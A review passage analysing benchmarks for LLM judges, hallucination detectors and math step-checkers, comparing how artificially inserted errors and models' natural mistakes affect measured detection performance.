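With five attempts, a question that the model gets wrong half the time has a 94% chance of staying in the set, while one that it gets wrong 95% of the time has only a 23% chance. The pairs therefore come mostly from questions that the model answers inconsistently. The set leaves out firm misconceptions that the model repeats on every attempt, although a judge could easily share them.

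### Checking an answer and solving the question

Tan and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and counted a judge as wrong if its verdict changed. GPT-4o scored 56.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3%. The team later updated the paper with newer models, including o3-mini, which scored 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting. They describe GPT-4o's results as only slightly better than random guessing. That is true if a judge guesses once per pair and keeps its guess in both orders, which would score about 50%, but a judge that guessed again for each order would score about 25%.

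By late 2026, Opus 5.5 with thinking had reached 94.7% and GPT-5.6 with reasoning 93.1%, according to Subramanian. These scores use a more lenient rule than the original, averaging the judge's probabilities over the two orders. The choice of rule matters little for these two judges because they rarely changed their verdicts when the order was swapped. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed its verdict in 29.3% of the pairs, so its score of 70.1% would have been about 55% under the original rule. The trained judges in *VERA* were also far from solving the benchmark, at 57% and 62%.

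Reasoning helps much more on JudgeBench than on LLMBar. It raised GPT-5.6's accuracy by 8.7 points on JudgeBench and by 1.8 on LLMBar. A likely reason is that a judge often has to work out the solution to see which answer is wrong. When Tan and colleagues had models solve the questions directly, each model's overall accuracy was close to its accuracy as a judge, except for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged better than it solved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. (The match was worse within subjects. On coding, Claude solved 88.1% of the problems but picked the right program only 64.3% of the time.)

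Subramanian found more direct evidence with Kev-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that gives a verdict without reasoning first. It scored 66.6% on JudgeBench, and 88.0% when it could compare each answer with a short solution written by GPT-5.6.

Models find it especially hard to judge pairs of their own answers. Tan and colleagues made a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, and Claude's score fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. Some of that drop is due to Claude's pairs being harder, since four judges in Subramanian's study, none of them a version of Claude, scored 5 to 9 points lower on them than on GPT-4o's. The remaining 10 to 14 points or so may come from Claude judging its own work, though the two studies used different judges and scoring rules.

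The harder Claude pairs are also a reason to be cautious about the recent scores. A judge that gets 94.7% of GPT-4o's pairs right has shown it can recognise a 2024 model's errors. A stronger model's errors may be harder to recognise, and researchers would have to repeat the procedure with current models to find out.

### Can artificial mistakes tell us anything about real ones?

Kamoi and colleagues criticise data sets in which a model makes mistakes on purpose, and say that artificial mistakes "cannot evaluate error detection in realistic settings". They cite LLMBar as an example, although only 47 of its 419 pairs fit this description. They don't test the claim, because all the answers in their paper are genuine attempts at a task.

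GPT-4's scores on LLMBar and ReaLMistake are hard to compare because the tasks differ. An LLMBar judge has to choose the better of two answers, while a ReaLMistake judge sees a single answer and can let it pass. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 picked the better answer in 73% of LLMBar's adversarial pairs, even with the simplest prompt, but caught only 7 to 48% of the errors in its own ReaLMistake answers. It flagged only about 4% of its own fact checks as wrong, and it was right each time. It might have done much better if it had been forced to choose between a sound answer and a faulty one.

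Subramanian's results allow a fairer comparison, because the same judges compared pairs of answers on both LLMBar and JudgeBench. Across the 14 fast decision models and four general-purpose judges in the main comparison, the two scores have a correlation of 0.77. LLMBar's mostly constructed pairs can therefore give a fair idea of which judges are much better at recognising models' own errors in JudgeBench.

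These benchmarks are less reliable for choosing between similar judges. Of the decision models, Clef scored slightly higher than Microsoft Decision-1 on JudgeBench (76.0% to 74.6%) but much lower on LLMBar (64.0% to 86.6%). The origin of the errors may not explain this reversal, since LLMBar tests instruction following and JudgeBench tests correctness. The way of asking also mattered, as Clef's LLMBar score rose to 81.1% when it rated each answer separately against a checklist.

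"Cannot" is therefore too strong. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a detection rate on artificial mistakes isn't an estimate of the detection rate in use. But the same is true of detection rates on ReaLMistake. Its tasks are unusual, many of its questions contain planted falsehoods, and most of its answers are wrong, so the rates may not match those for a model's everyday mistakes.

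### Adversarial and inserted are different properties

An error is classed as inserted only by its origin, while a test item is adversarial if somebody made or selected it to mislead a judge. The two are easy to confuse in LLMBar because its natural pairs weren't filtered for difficulty, while its adversarial pairs were constructed and then kept only if they misled ChatGPT. The drop in accuracy from the natural part to the adversarial part therefore can't show how much of the difficulty comes from construction and how much from selection. To separate them, the team could have put the natural pairs through the same filter, or tested judges on the constructed pairs before filtering.

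Inserted errors can be trivial to spot. When asked to write unhelpful answers for LLMBar, GPT-4 mostly produced answers that were either correct or obviously wrong. The team discarded its explanation of why 4/16 equals 1/4, which said that the number 4 was "playing a game of hide and seek in the fraction".

The fallacy set in CALM, an existing test of judges' biases, also contains inserted errors that are easy to notice. Somebody put flawed reasoning into the better of two answers, and the judge should then switch to the other one. Kev-4B did so 97% of the time and Opus 5.5 93% of the time, according to Subramanian. On JudgeBench, Opus led by 28 points. The fallacy set would therefore have suggested that a model with 4 billion parameters was at least as good a judge as Opus. (Some of Opus's apparent misses may have been reasonable, since an answer with one added fallacy can still be better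 than its rival.)

Natural errors can be difficult because of how researchers select them. In JudgeBench, GPT-4o made every mistake while trying to answer correctly. Tan and colleagues picked questions it answered inconsistently, because they expected a model to have trouble judging answers to such questions if it couldn't answer them reliably itself. They didn't filter the pairs against a judge, but the pairs still separated judges about as well as LLMBar's adversarial ones. Across five models, the best and worst scored 31 points apart on JudgeBench and 33 points apart on LLMBar's adversarial part.

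An item is adversarial only for particular judges. LLMBar's filter used ChatGPT, and GPT-4 already got most of the remaining pairs right in 2023. Whether an error was inserted, however, does not depend on the judge. A benchmark's description should therefore include where its errors came from and which judge, if any, its builders used to select them.

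## Invented and genuine hallucinations: does odd style give the inserted ones away?

The answers in JudgeBench are unedited, but many tests of hallucination detection use edited text, where a detector could spot inserted errors from traces of the editing. Researchers have checked for this by testing detectors developed on one kind of error, natural or inserted, on the other kind, by rewriting true text without changing its facts, and by hiding the evidence a detector would need to find a real mistake.

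### Why an edited passage can stand out

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and picking among the likelier ones. A natural hallucination is therefore text that the model itself rated as fairly probable. An inserted error comes from another writer, and the model might never have produced those words. Call the negative logarithm of a text's probability its surprise. If $p$ is the model's distribution over texts and $q$ is the distribution of whoever inserts the errors, the average surprise is

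$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log p(x)] = H(p), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[-\log p(x)] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p).$$

Here $H$ measures how varied each writer's text is. The last term is zero if the inserter writes exactly as the model does, and positive otherwise. Edited text isn't always more surprising overall, because an inserter with very predictable prose has a low $H(q)$. The formula doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a correct sentence from the same inserter would stand out just as much.

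Judges react to how probable a text is. Perplexity measures this and falls as text becomes more probable. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that the summaries GPT-4 rated highest had lower perplexity than those experts rated highest. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that nearly all the judges it tested favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did.

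*Who Judges Matters* (2026) measured the effect with the judges' own probabilities. Judges gave each token an average log-probability of −0.69 (a typical probability of about 50%) when the text came from a model in their own family and −1.38 (about 25%) when it came from another. Judges also favoured their own family's answers, and accounting for the difference in probability shrank that preference by 61%. *Who Judges Matters* does not claim that predictability causes the preference, since something else, such as quality, could make a text both more predictable and better liked.

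These three studies concern ordinary answers, not inserted errors. If the same bias towards familiar text affects tests with inserted errors, it could make them too easy when the judge compares a model's own correct answer with a clumsily edited version, because the correct answer would read as more familiar. It could make them too hard when a person wrote the correct answer and a model wrote the false one.

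Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, examined the probabilities that models assign to hallucinated answers. They report AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random sound one, so guessing gives 0.5. With Llama 3.3 70B, the average log-probability of an answer was close to guessing on both kinds of error. It scored 0.49 on HaluEval, where ChatGPT had written the false answers on purpose, and 0.52 on RAGTruth, where experts had marked natural errors in answers based on retrieved documents.

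A classifier that also used the lowest token probability, the variance and similar statistics scored 0.87 on HaluEval and 0.52 on RAGTruth. One would expect this gap if an inserted error is a few improbable words in an otherwise ordinary answer. But the HaluEval prompts contained both the correct and the false answer, which also changes how predictable each one is. The classifier also scored 0.76 on HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu count as freely generated, so the contrast between inserted and freely generated errors isn't consistent.

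Their most striking result has the same problem. On HaluEval, the score of a detector that reads the model's internal signals dropped from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model generated fresh answers. The change replaced inserted errors with natural ones and also took the answers out of the prompt, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from style. They also report that a simple comparison of wording scored 0.98. However, the published formula gives one number for each pair of answers, and it is unclear how that number could rank one answer above the other.

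### What a probe learns from each kind of error

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) make a cleaner comparison. They collected natural and inserted hallucinations for three tasks: summarising news articles, replying in a conversation using a given fact, and describing a restaurant from a list of attributes.

For the natural set, Llama 2 13B did the tasks, and three annotators marked the smallest passages that the source didn't support. For two of the tasks, the team adjusted the number of examples in the prompt until both sound and hallucinated answers were common, so some of these errors were elicited. For the inserted set, people added errors to human-written summaries in the news task. In the other two tasks, the team left the human-written answer alone and changed the source. For example, they deleted the source attribute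 that identified Clowns as a pub, which made the sentence "Close to The Sorrento you can find Clowns pub" a hallucination.

They then trained probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes each token. The probe for whole answers calculates

$$P(\text{hallucination}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\bar{\mathbf{h}}), \qquad \bar{\mathbf{h}} = \sum_i \alpha_i \mathbf{h}_i ,$$

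where $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the hidden state at token $i$, $\alpha_i$ is the weight that the probe gives to that token, $\mathbf{w}$ holds the numbers that it learns in training, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The team trained a probe at every layer and combined their outputs. When Llama had not written an answer itself, they fed the text in and recorded the hidden states.

The table gives F1 scores. The guessing rows matter because F1 rises with the share of wrong answers in a set. For the natural sets, these rows give the score of the paper's best random guesser. In the inserted sets, half the answers are wrong, so flagging every answer as wrong would score 0.67.

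| Trained on | Tested on | News summaries | Conversation replies | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Inserted | Natural | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Guessing | Natural | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Inserted | Inserted | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Natural | Inserted | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Guessing | Inserted | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The 0.17 is the score of a probe trained on natural errors in news summaries and tested on inserted ones. A separate table in the paper lists 0.66 for the reverse test, which confirms the direction. A score this far below guessing means that the probe flagged very little. If at least half of its flags were correct, it caught only about 10% of the inserted errors.

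So these inserted errors did not stand out at all to a detector trained on natural ones. An edited summary is still mostly the original writer's prose, and the probe had learned to recognise Llama's mistakes in Llama's prose. The threshold may also have contributed, since only 28% of the natural summaries contained a hallucination and the probe had therefore learned to flag sparingly. CH-Wang and colleagues suspect that annotators also used different criteria for what to mark in the two sets.

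On the other two tasks, the probes seem to transfer much better, but only in one direction. Probes trained on natural errors detected inserted ones well, scoring 0.90 and 0.94. Probes trained on inserted errors scored 0.83 and 0.71 on natural ones, which is barely better than guessing for conversations and no better for restaurants. The news probe's 0.66 is lower than both of these scores but a larger improvement over guessing.

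Odd wording in the answers can't explain this, because nobody had edited them. A more likely reason is that the inserted errors were cruder. The team had removed restaurant attributes at random or replaced them with random ones, and a probe can learn to detect such mismatches without learning to detect subtler ones. The probe may also have detected something unnatural in the altered sources, so the result doesn't entirely rule out traces of editing as a cause.

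The study also tested whether a model's hidden states can reveal hallucinations in text it didn't write. Probes on the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2 detected the 13B version's hallucinations about equally well. This makes it less likely that inserted errors look different mainly because the probed model didn't write them, although models from one family probably write in similar ways.

### Rewriting true articles without changing the facts

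A falsified version of a text differs from the original in both facts and style, while a harmless rewrite differs only in style. If a detector flags the harmless rewrite as often as the falsified version, it is reacting to the rewriting. OpenAI's classifiers for tampered code had no harmless rewrites as a control.

Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Speech*, ran this control on Russian news. Their main data set pairs true articles written by people in English, Russian and Kazakh with versions that a language model rewrote to include falsehoods, so only the false articles are a model's work. They trained two text classifiers, ReMBERT and mDeBERTa, to tell the true articles from the false ones without seeing the source article or any other evidence.

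For the control, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rewrite 290 truthful Russian articles, with an instruction not to introduce any falsehoods. The same model had written the falsified Russian versions. They also collected 290 false stories that the fact-checking site factcheck.kz had debunked. Of these, 225 had circulated in Russian, and the team translated the other 65 from Kazakh. The table shows how often each classifier flagged each kind of text.

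| Text | ReMBERT | mDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| True, human-written | 35.2% | 22.1% |
| True, rewritten by the model | 100.0% | 58.6% |
| False, rewritten by the model | 98.6% | 89.3% |
| False, human-written | 100.0% | 96.2% |

If $f$ is the flag rate, the difference between falsified and original articles splits into two steps:

$$f_{\text{model, false}} - f_{\text{human, true}} = \big(f_{\text{model, true}} - f_{\text{human, true}}\big) + \big(f_{\text{model, false}} - f_{\text{model, true}}\big).$$

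The first step is the effect of rewriting and the second is the effect of the falsehoods. Rewriting accounts for the whole 63-point difference for ReMBERT, but only 36.5 of 67.2 points (54%) for mDeBERTa. The two classifiers relied on style to very different degrees, even though they had the same training data. These shares assume that Gemini's "harmless" rewrites introduced no mistakes, since any mistake would make style look more important than it was.

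Yet both classifiers, ReMBERT and mDeBERTa, did at least as well on real stories as on synthetic ones. ReMBERT's macro-F1 (the average of its F1 for true and for false articles) was 0.819 on the real Russian stories and 0.786 on the synthetic test. On the Kazakh versions, it was 0.883 and 0.863. Style dominated ReMBERT's verdicts on rewritten text, but its scores on inserted errors did not overstate its performance on these natural ones.

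Aristombayeva and colleagues take this as evidence that the classifiers respond to truth as well as to machine style. That may be too generous, because debunked stories also differ from news-site articles in source and register, as the paper acknowledges. A classifier with no evidence to check a text against can only judge how it reads and how plausible it seems. It could do well here by flagging whatever doesn't read like professional news, including machine rewrites and rumours. Some of the people who wrote the false stories may also have been lying, so these falsehoods are not quite the natural errors of this comparison.

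*HalluPeer* (2026) also found that detectors trained only on inserted hallucinations, in this case in reviews of scientific papers, could catch genuine ones. Annotators found 20 genuine hallucinations in 1,161 real reviews, and a detector built on Qwen3-32B caught all 20. It also flagged 22.1% of the other reviews, or about 250 false alarms. With only 20 cases, the true detection rate could be as low as about 83%, and the annotators may have missed hallucinations that were harder to notice.

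*HalluPeer* also tested whether the detectors had learned to recognize the style of one inserting model. They were trained on errors inserted by Qwen3-32B, and their F1 for spotting hallucinated reviews changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average when Mistral or Llama models inserted the errors instead. The detectors therefore probably didn't rely on traits specific to Qwen. They could still have relied on traces that all inserting models leave, which only a test with harmless rewrites, where a model rewords the text without adding errors, would reveal.

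### Hiding the source from the detector

Translation allows a different test, because a translation is wrong only in relation to its source. A detector that never sees the source has to rely on how the translation reads. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) inserted errors into English translations of Sinhala sentences. Programs swapped names, changed numbers, replaced words with their opposites or exchanged subject and object, turning "The manager contacted the client" into "The client contacted the manager". A translation model with its randomness turned up also produced loose rewordings of some sentences.

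A detector trained and tested with the Sinhala source reached an AUROC of 0.970, and one trained and tested without it reached 0.850. Guessing would score 0.5, so the English alone was enough to achieve most of the full detector's improvement over chance. The gap was larger when the detectors had to mark the individual wrong words, where F1 was 0.841 with the source and 0.622 without it.

Not all of that is an editing trace. Swapping "increase" for "decrease" can produce an implausible claim in good English, and a natural mistranslation can be implausible too. Traces were also more likely than usual in this data, because 43% of the false translations in the full collection had been altered in two ways.

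The detector with access to the source evidently used it. When the researchers paired correct translations with the wrong Sinhala sentences, it flagged all of them, compared with 4.5% when the translations were paired with the right ones. Its AUROC fell to chance when they removed the source. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke conclude that the detector relies on the source rather than on surface artefacts. The evidence that it relies on the source is convincing, but it doesn't rule out that the detector also uses artefacts. Without a source the detector flagged every sentence, so that test can't show whether it uses artefacts when the source is present.

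They had no labelled natural mistranslations, so their study doesn't show how far the 0.970 would fall on them. *HalOmi* (2023) made a related comparison in other languages, between natural translations and translations from a deliberately disturbed model. It found that conclusions about which detection methods work on the disturbed translations were unlikely to hold for the natural ones.

### The oddest insertions are not always the easiest to catch

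Results from Jing and colleagues suggest that judges do not react most strongly to the oddest insertions, though they should if odd style were the main clue. The team took 51 five-sentence summaries and replaced the sentences one at a time with versions in which GPT-4o had either changed a fact or added one. The insertions included the booking that cost about as much as an iPhone 14, and the added facts were often so out of place that the team found them funny.

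GPT-4, as the judge, gave the untouched summaries an average of 4.90 out of 5. The average fell to 3.23 when one sentence contained a changed fact, but only to 4.13 when one contained an added fact. This is partly because the instructions allowed a summary with a middling score to contain some unverifiable information. But HHEM, a small classifier that received no such instructions, showed the same pattern, averaging 1.55 when every sentence contained a changed fact and 3.27 when every sentence contained an added one. Both seem to have responded more to contradiction than to oddness.

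Test builders can also try to remove the odd style. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) describes a method for inserting hallucinations that match the style of normal answers. Language models given only a prompt with examples detected them at slightly better than chance. This could mean that style had helped detectors on earlier tests, or that the new errors were subtler. Detectors trained on the new data did much better, and the improvement carried over to other tasks and to hallucinations generated by other models.

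Natural errors leave surface traces too. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that models' hallucinated answers tend to be longer than their sound ones and vary more in length, and that length alone can detect hallucinations as well as more elaborate methods. An error inserted by changing one word barely alters the answer's length, so it lacks a clue that a natural error would often provide. That would make inserted errors harder to detect, so a detector that relies on style could score too low on an inserted set as easily as too high.

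### Newspaper corrections and the share that style can explain

The largest gap in these studies comes from newspaper articles. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) studied 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published. Typical mistakes were "Washington State" for "Oregon State", "sales" for "operating profit" and "per barrel" for "per gallon". Another common type was a name with the wrong Japanese characters but the right pronunciation.

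They then wrote programs to imitate seven of these types. The programs replaced every occurrence of one name, number, unit or other word in a sound article, so that the article stayed consistent. This produced 1,100 faulty test cases, and the team added 100 unaltered ones. They also turned the real corrections into 147 test cases, keeping only mistakes that could be fixed by replacing words. GPT-5.4 had to find the errors without looking anything up.

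| GPT-5.4's F1 | Synthetic errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the sentence | 43.8% | 10.6% |
| Marking the words | 52.0% | 16.9% |

The mix of error types can't explain much of this. On a similar synthetic set from Wikinews, GPT-5.4's word-level score ranged from 34.0% for dates to 70.2% for numbers with the wrong order of magnitude, so no mix of those types would average 16.9%. The real set can also include wrong synonyms and a few miscellaneous errors that the programs didn't imitate, but too few to make up the difference.

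The researchers also sorted the synthetic cases by what a reader would need to spot the error. In 75 of them, awkward grammar or the replacement word alone was enough, as in an article that gave a company's results for the period "from April to April". In 30 others, the replacement had not created an error. Most of the rest required knowledge of the world, and some contradicted the surrounding text, as when a chain of shops "decreased" from 306 branches to 693. Such a contradiction may be a by-product of the edit, but a reader has to understand the text to notice it, so it isn't an editing trace.

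These counts allow a rough estimate of how much style contributed. If GPT-5.4 caught all 75 awkward cases, and each test case counts as one error, leaving them out would lower the word-level score from 52% to about 47% and the sentence-level score from 44% to about 40%. Visible awkwardness would then explain four or five points of a gap of 33 to 35, or about an eighth. The true share could be smaller, since GPT-5.4 probably missed some of the 75. It could also be larger, because a model may respond to slightly improbable words that no reader would notice.

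Difficulty probably explains most of the remainder. The real errors had got past Nikkei's writers and editors, so they were plausible enough to fool people who knew the subject. The programs chose many of their replacements with little regard for plausibility. Iwamoto and colleagues suggest that real corrections also depend more on background knowledge that the article doesn't state.

An eighth is the best available figure for small edits to human-written text, although it comes from one model and one newspaper. It doesn't apply when a model has rewritten the whole text and the detector is given no evidence. In the Russian study, style accounted for between half and all of the extra flags on falsified articles, depending on the classifier. But neither classifier did worse on the human-written falsehoods, so there was no gap to attribute to style.

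## Errors in mathematical solutions: altered steps, models' own mistakes and students' work

Most steps in a mathematical solution use the result of an earlier one. Changing a single step can therefore leave a clue unrelated to style, because later steps may still use the original, correct value. Several benchmarks test how well models check mathematical solutions, some with altered steps and others with real mistakes by models or students.

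### Finding the first wrong step

A checker receives a problem and a solution in numbered steps. It has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. Suppose the problem asks for the cost of fencing a rectangular garden 8 metres long and 5 metres wide, when fencing costs 4 dollars a metre and a gate costs another 30 dollars.

| Step | Sound solution | Altered step | Natural mistake |
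|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distance around the garden | 2 × (8 + 5) = 26 | 8 + 5 = 13 | 8 + 5 = 13 |
| 2. Cost of the fencing | 26 × 4 = 104 | 26 × 4 = 104 | 13 × 4 = 52 |
| 3. Cost with the gate | 104 + 30 = 134 | 104 + 30 = 134 | 52 + 30 = 82 |

Both faulty solutions go wrong in step 1, where they add two sides of the garden instead of four. In the natural case, the solver uses the resulting 13 metres in later steps, and the arithmetic there is valid, so a checker has to know how to calculate a rectangle's perimeter to find the error. In the altered case, somebody changed step 1 of a sound solution and left the rest alone. The 13 metres in step 1 becomes 26 without explanation, so a checker could detect a mistake just by comparing the two numbers.

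But the mismatch doesn't show which step is wrong. A checker might accept step 1 and flag the unexplained 26 in step 2, which would count as a miss. Process reward models are especially likely to do this. They typically score each step from only the problem and the steps so far, so their input at step 1 is the same for both faulty solutions. A general language model acting as a critic can read the whole solution before it answers.

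*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a real example of a mistake that later steps build on. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° equals cos 568°. It correctly reduced 568° to 208°, but then used the false rule that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ), from which it correctly derived cos 28°. The right answer is n = 152. Nothing after the false rule contradicts it, so a checker has to know that the rule is false.

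The task is to find only the first error, because it is often debatable whether later steps are wrong. In the natural version of the garden problem, for example, 13 × 4 = 52 is correct arithmetic, but the fencing does not cost 52 dollars.

### How the two benchmarks got their errors

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions by 12 Qwen and Llama models to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. Experts with doctoral-level training found an error in 2,221 of them. The experts had reference solutions, and at least three had to agree on each label. The team dropped a solution if no three of the first five experts agreed, which happened in about 30% of cases. This probably removed many solutions whose errors are hard to locate. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded cases may have involved particularly difficult problems.

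Among solutions with a right final answer, the experts also found a wrong step in 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem collections, and in 3.5% of those from GSM8K, the easiest. A right answer after a wrong step is therefore not a reliable sign that somebody altered the solution.

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* by having GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to include particular kinds of fault. Its 6,216 cases average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are faulty. In 165 of the cases, the solution is different but still correct. About a quarter of the cases test for unnecessary or circular steps, which PRMBench counts as faults even if everything in them is true.

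Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged more than 92% of the alterations to be correct and reasonable. One published case shows how an alteration can go wrong. The original solution calculates a product as 1/8. GPT-4o inserted several steps that use a formula for the sum of two sines, although the solution needs their product, and that give the square root of 2. The altered solution still gives 1/8 and adds that "the mistake didn't change the value of x".

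A checker can notice that remark without knowing any trigonometry. But PRMBench labels it as a sound step, so GPT-4o and a Gemini model both lost credit for rejecting it. GPT-4o lost credit on none of the other 15 steps. PRMBench also labels the formula for the sum of sines as faulty, and Gemini lost credit for accepting it, although the formula is true but irrelevant to the problem.

It is less clear how much contradictions help checkers in general. GPT-4o was used to create 758 cases with a deliberate contradiction between steps. If contradictions were a strong clue, checkers should score higher on these cases than on other false statements. Qwen2.5-Math-72B did, scoring 72 on the contradictions and an average of 58 on three other kinds of false statement. Open language models as a group scored 61 on the contradictions and 58 on the other kinds. But process reward models scored 58 and 61,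 and proprietary models scored 69 and 71. The comparison is rough because the other kinds may also contain accidental contradictions. It suggests that the clue helps some critics but does little for checkers that can't look ahead.

### Do the two benchmarks rank checkers alike?

Let $a$ be the share of faulty solutions in which a checker finds the first error, and $b$ the share of sound solutions that it accepts. ProcessBench combines them as

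$$F = \frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

which is low if either share is low. On olympiad problems, for example, Llama-3.3-70B accepted 94% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 31% of the faulty ones, so its score was 47. PRMBench instead labels every step and averages two F1 scores, one for sound steps and one for faulty ones. The levels of the two scores are therefore not comparable, but the order of the checkers is.

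Nine checkers, all from 2023 or 2024, appear in both papers. The table's middle column covers only ProcessBench's problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems that PRM800K also uses. The language models' scores in that column are based on a single attempt, whereas the main results for open-source models could be based on a vote over eight attempts.

| Checker | ProcessBench, all problems | ProcessBench, MATH only, one attempt | PRMBench |
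|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 88.9 | 68.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.5 | 56.3 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 63.6 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 45.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 53.6 | 65.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 36.4 | 48.0 | 61.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 31.5 | 29.5 | 47.0 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 28.4 | 33.4 | 54.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | 33.8 | 54.2 |

The main ProcessBench scores and the PRMBench scores have a rank correlation of 0.83. Using the middle column instead of the first raises the correlation to 0.95, and the two rankings then differ only by three swaps between neighbours. Most of the disagreement in the main results therefore seems to come from harder problems and voting, and the source of the errors seems to matter less.

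Some correlation was likely anyway, because the nine checkers differ so much in strength. The swaps all involve checkers within 3 points of each other on the ProcessBench problems from MATH, so the choice of benchmark could still determine which of two similar checkers ranks higher.

The gap between models can also differ greatly between benchmarks. On the MATH problems, o1-mini leads Skywork-PRM-7B by 35 points on ProcessBench but by fewer than 4 on PRMBench, partly because o1-mini missed many of PRMBench's inserted faults. It found the first error in 83.5% of the faulty solutions to ProcessBench's MATH problems, but its accuracy on the first faulty step in PRMBench was 56.4%. GPT-4o did better on PRMBench, with 64.4% compared with 54.4% on ProcessBench.

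GPT-4o may have done better on inserted faults because they were scored more leniently, since ProcessBench also counts a checker as wrong if it flags an earlier, sound step. GPT-4o had also made the alterations itself, which may have helped it recognise them. Neither explanation works for o1-mini, which did worse on inserted faults despite the easier scoring. Leaving out unnecessary and circular steps would raise its score only from 56.4% to about 60%, so they account for little of the drop. Doubtful labels like the one on the sine formula may explain some of the rest. Song and colleagues tested o1-mini on only 394 cases, but that is too many for chance to produce such a gap.

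PRMBench alters published solutions, and a checker trained on PRM800K may have seen the originals, so it could notice a change without understanding the mathematics. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes all models trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench results for this reason. Familiarity with the originals doesn't guarantee a high score, though, since Llemma-PRM800k-7B scored only 52.0.

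Song and colleagues also checked whether PRMBench scores predict how useful a process reward model is. They had 13 such models choose the best of eight solutions that QwQ had written to each problem. The models' ranking on this task agreed weakly with their PRMBench ranking, at 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMBench score of the 13 but was among the best at choosing solutions.

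They conclude that process reward models are poor at detecting solutions that reach the right answer by faulty steps. That may be so, but the choosing test could hardly have agreed with PRMBench, because it gave full credit for any solution with a right final answer. The 13 models' average accuracies also all lay between 82.6% and 84.4%, so there was little difference to rank them by.

### The same error in a model's own answer and in someone else's

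Checking one's own work is a different task from checking another's. It is hard to study with natural errors, because a model that leaves its own mistake uncorrected may lack the knowledge to recognize it, or may have that knowledge and fail to check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) used inserted errors to separate these explanations.

The method places the same wrong text in two positions. In one condition, it appears in the user's message, and the model writes a reply. In the other, it appears at the start of the model's own answer, as if the model had already written it, and the model continues from there. A response counts as correct if it ends with the right answer. The blind spot is then

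$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's own answer})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{same error in the user's message})}.$$

If a model recovers from 90% of the errors in users' messages but only 18% of the same errors in its own answers, its blind spot is 80%, the relative drop in its recovery rate. A lack of knowledge can't explain the difference, because the model corrects most of these errors when they seem to come from a user.

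Tsui used three sets of errors. The first has 286 trivial errors, such as 1 + 1 = 3. For the second, GPT-4.1 inserted one mistake into each of 1,313 solutions to grade-school problems. The third has 448 PRM800K solutions with genuine model errors. Across 14 open models without extended reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%.

The second set also shows how a test builder can avoid the consistency clue. GPT-4.1 had to continue from its inserted mistake to a wrong final answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash then followed the faulty reasoning to check that it led to a wrong answer. In the garden example, this would make the altered solution the same as the natural one, which uses 13 metres throughout.

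The third set contains natural errors, but the tested models had not made them. To test models on their own natural errors, Tsui took three small models' faulty solutions from ProcessBench and showed each model its own mistakes in a user's message. For two of these models, the table gives the share of cases in which each reached the right answer.

| Source of the error | Qwen2.5-7B, error in its own answer | Qwen2.5-7B, error in the user's message | Llama-3.1-8B, error in its own answer | Llama-3.1-8B, error in the user's message |
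|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted by GPT-4.1 | 19.0% | 89.5% | 1.9% | 65.2% |
| Natural, by another model | 14.1% | 57.6% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| Natural, by the tested model | 0% by design | 6.4% | 0% by design | 9.9% |

The two zeros arise because the natural errors in the test are all mistakes that the model made and left uncorrected. Its success rate on them in its own answer is therefore zero before the experiment starts. The formula would give a blind spot of 100% for any model that corrected even one of them in a user's message, so Tsui treats the last row as a minimum. Across this test and a similar one with another collection, the models could recover from at least 4.3 to 10.8% of their own errors. Some of these successes may have come from trying the problem again.

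Tsui also warns that the 64.5% figure describes the experiment and doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in use. This caution is sensible, because inserted errors can show that a model has an ability it doesn't use, but not how many of its real mistakes it could correct with that ability.

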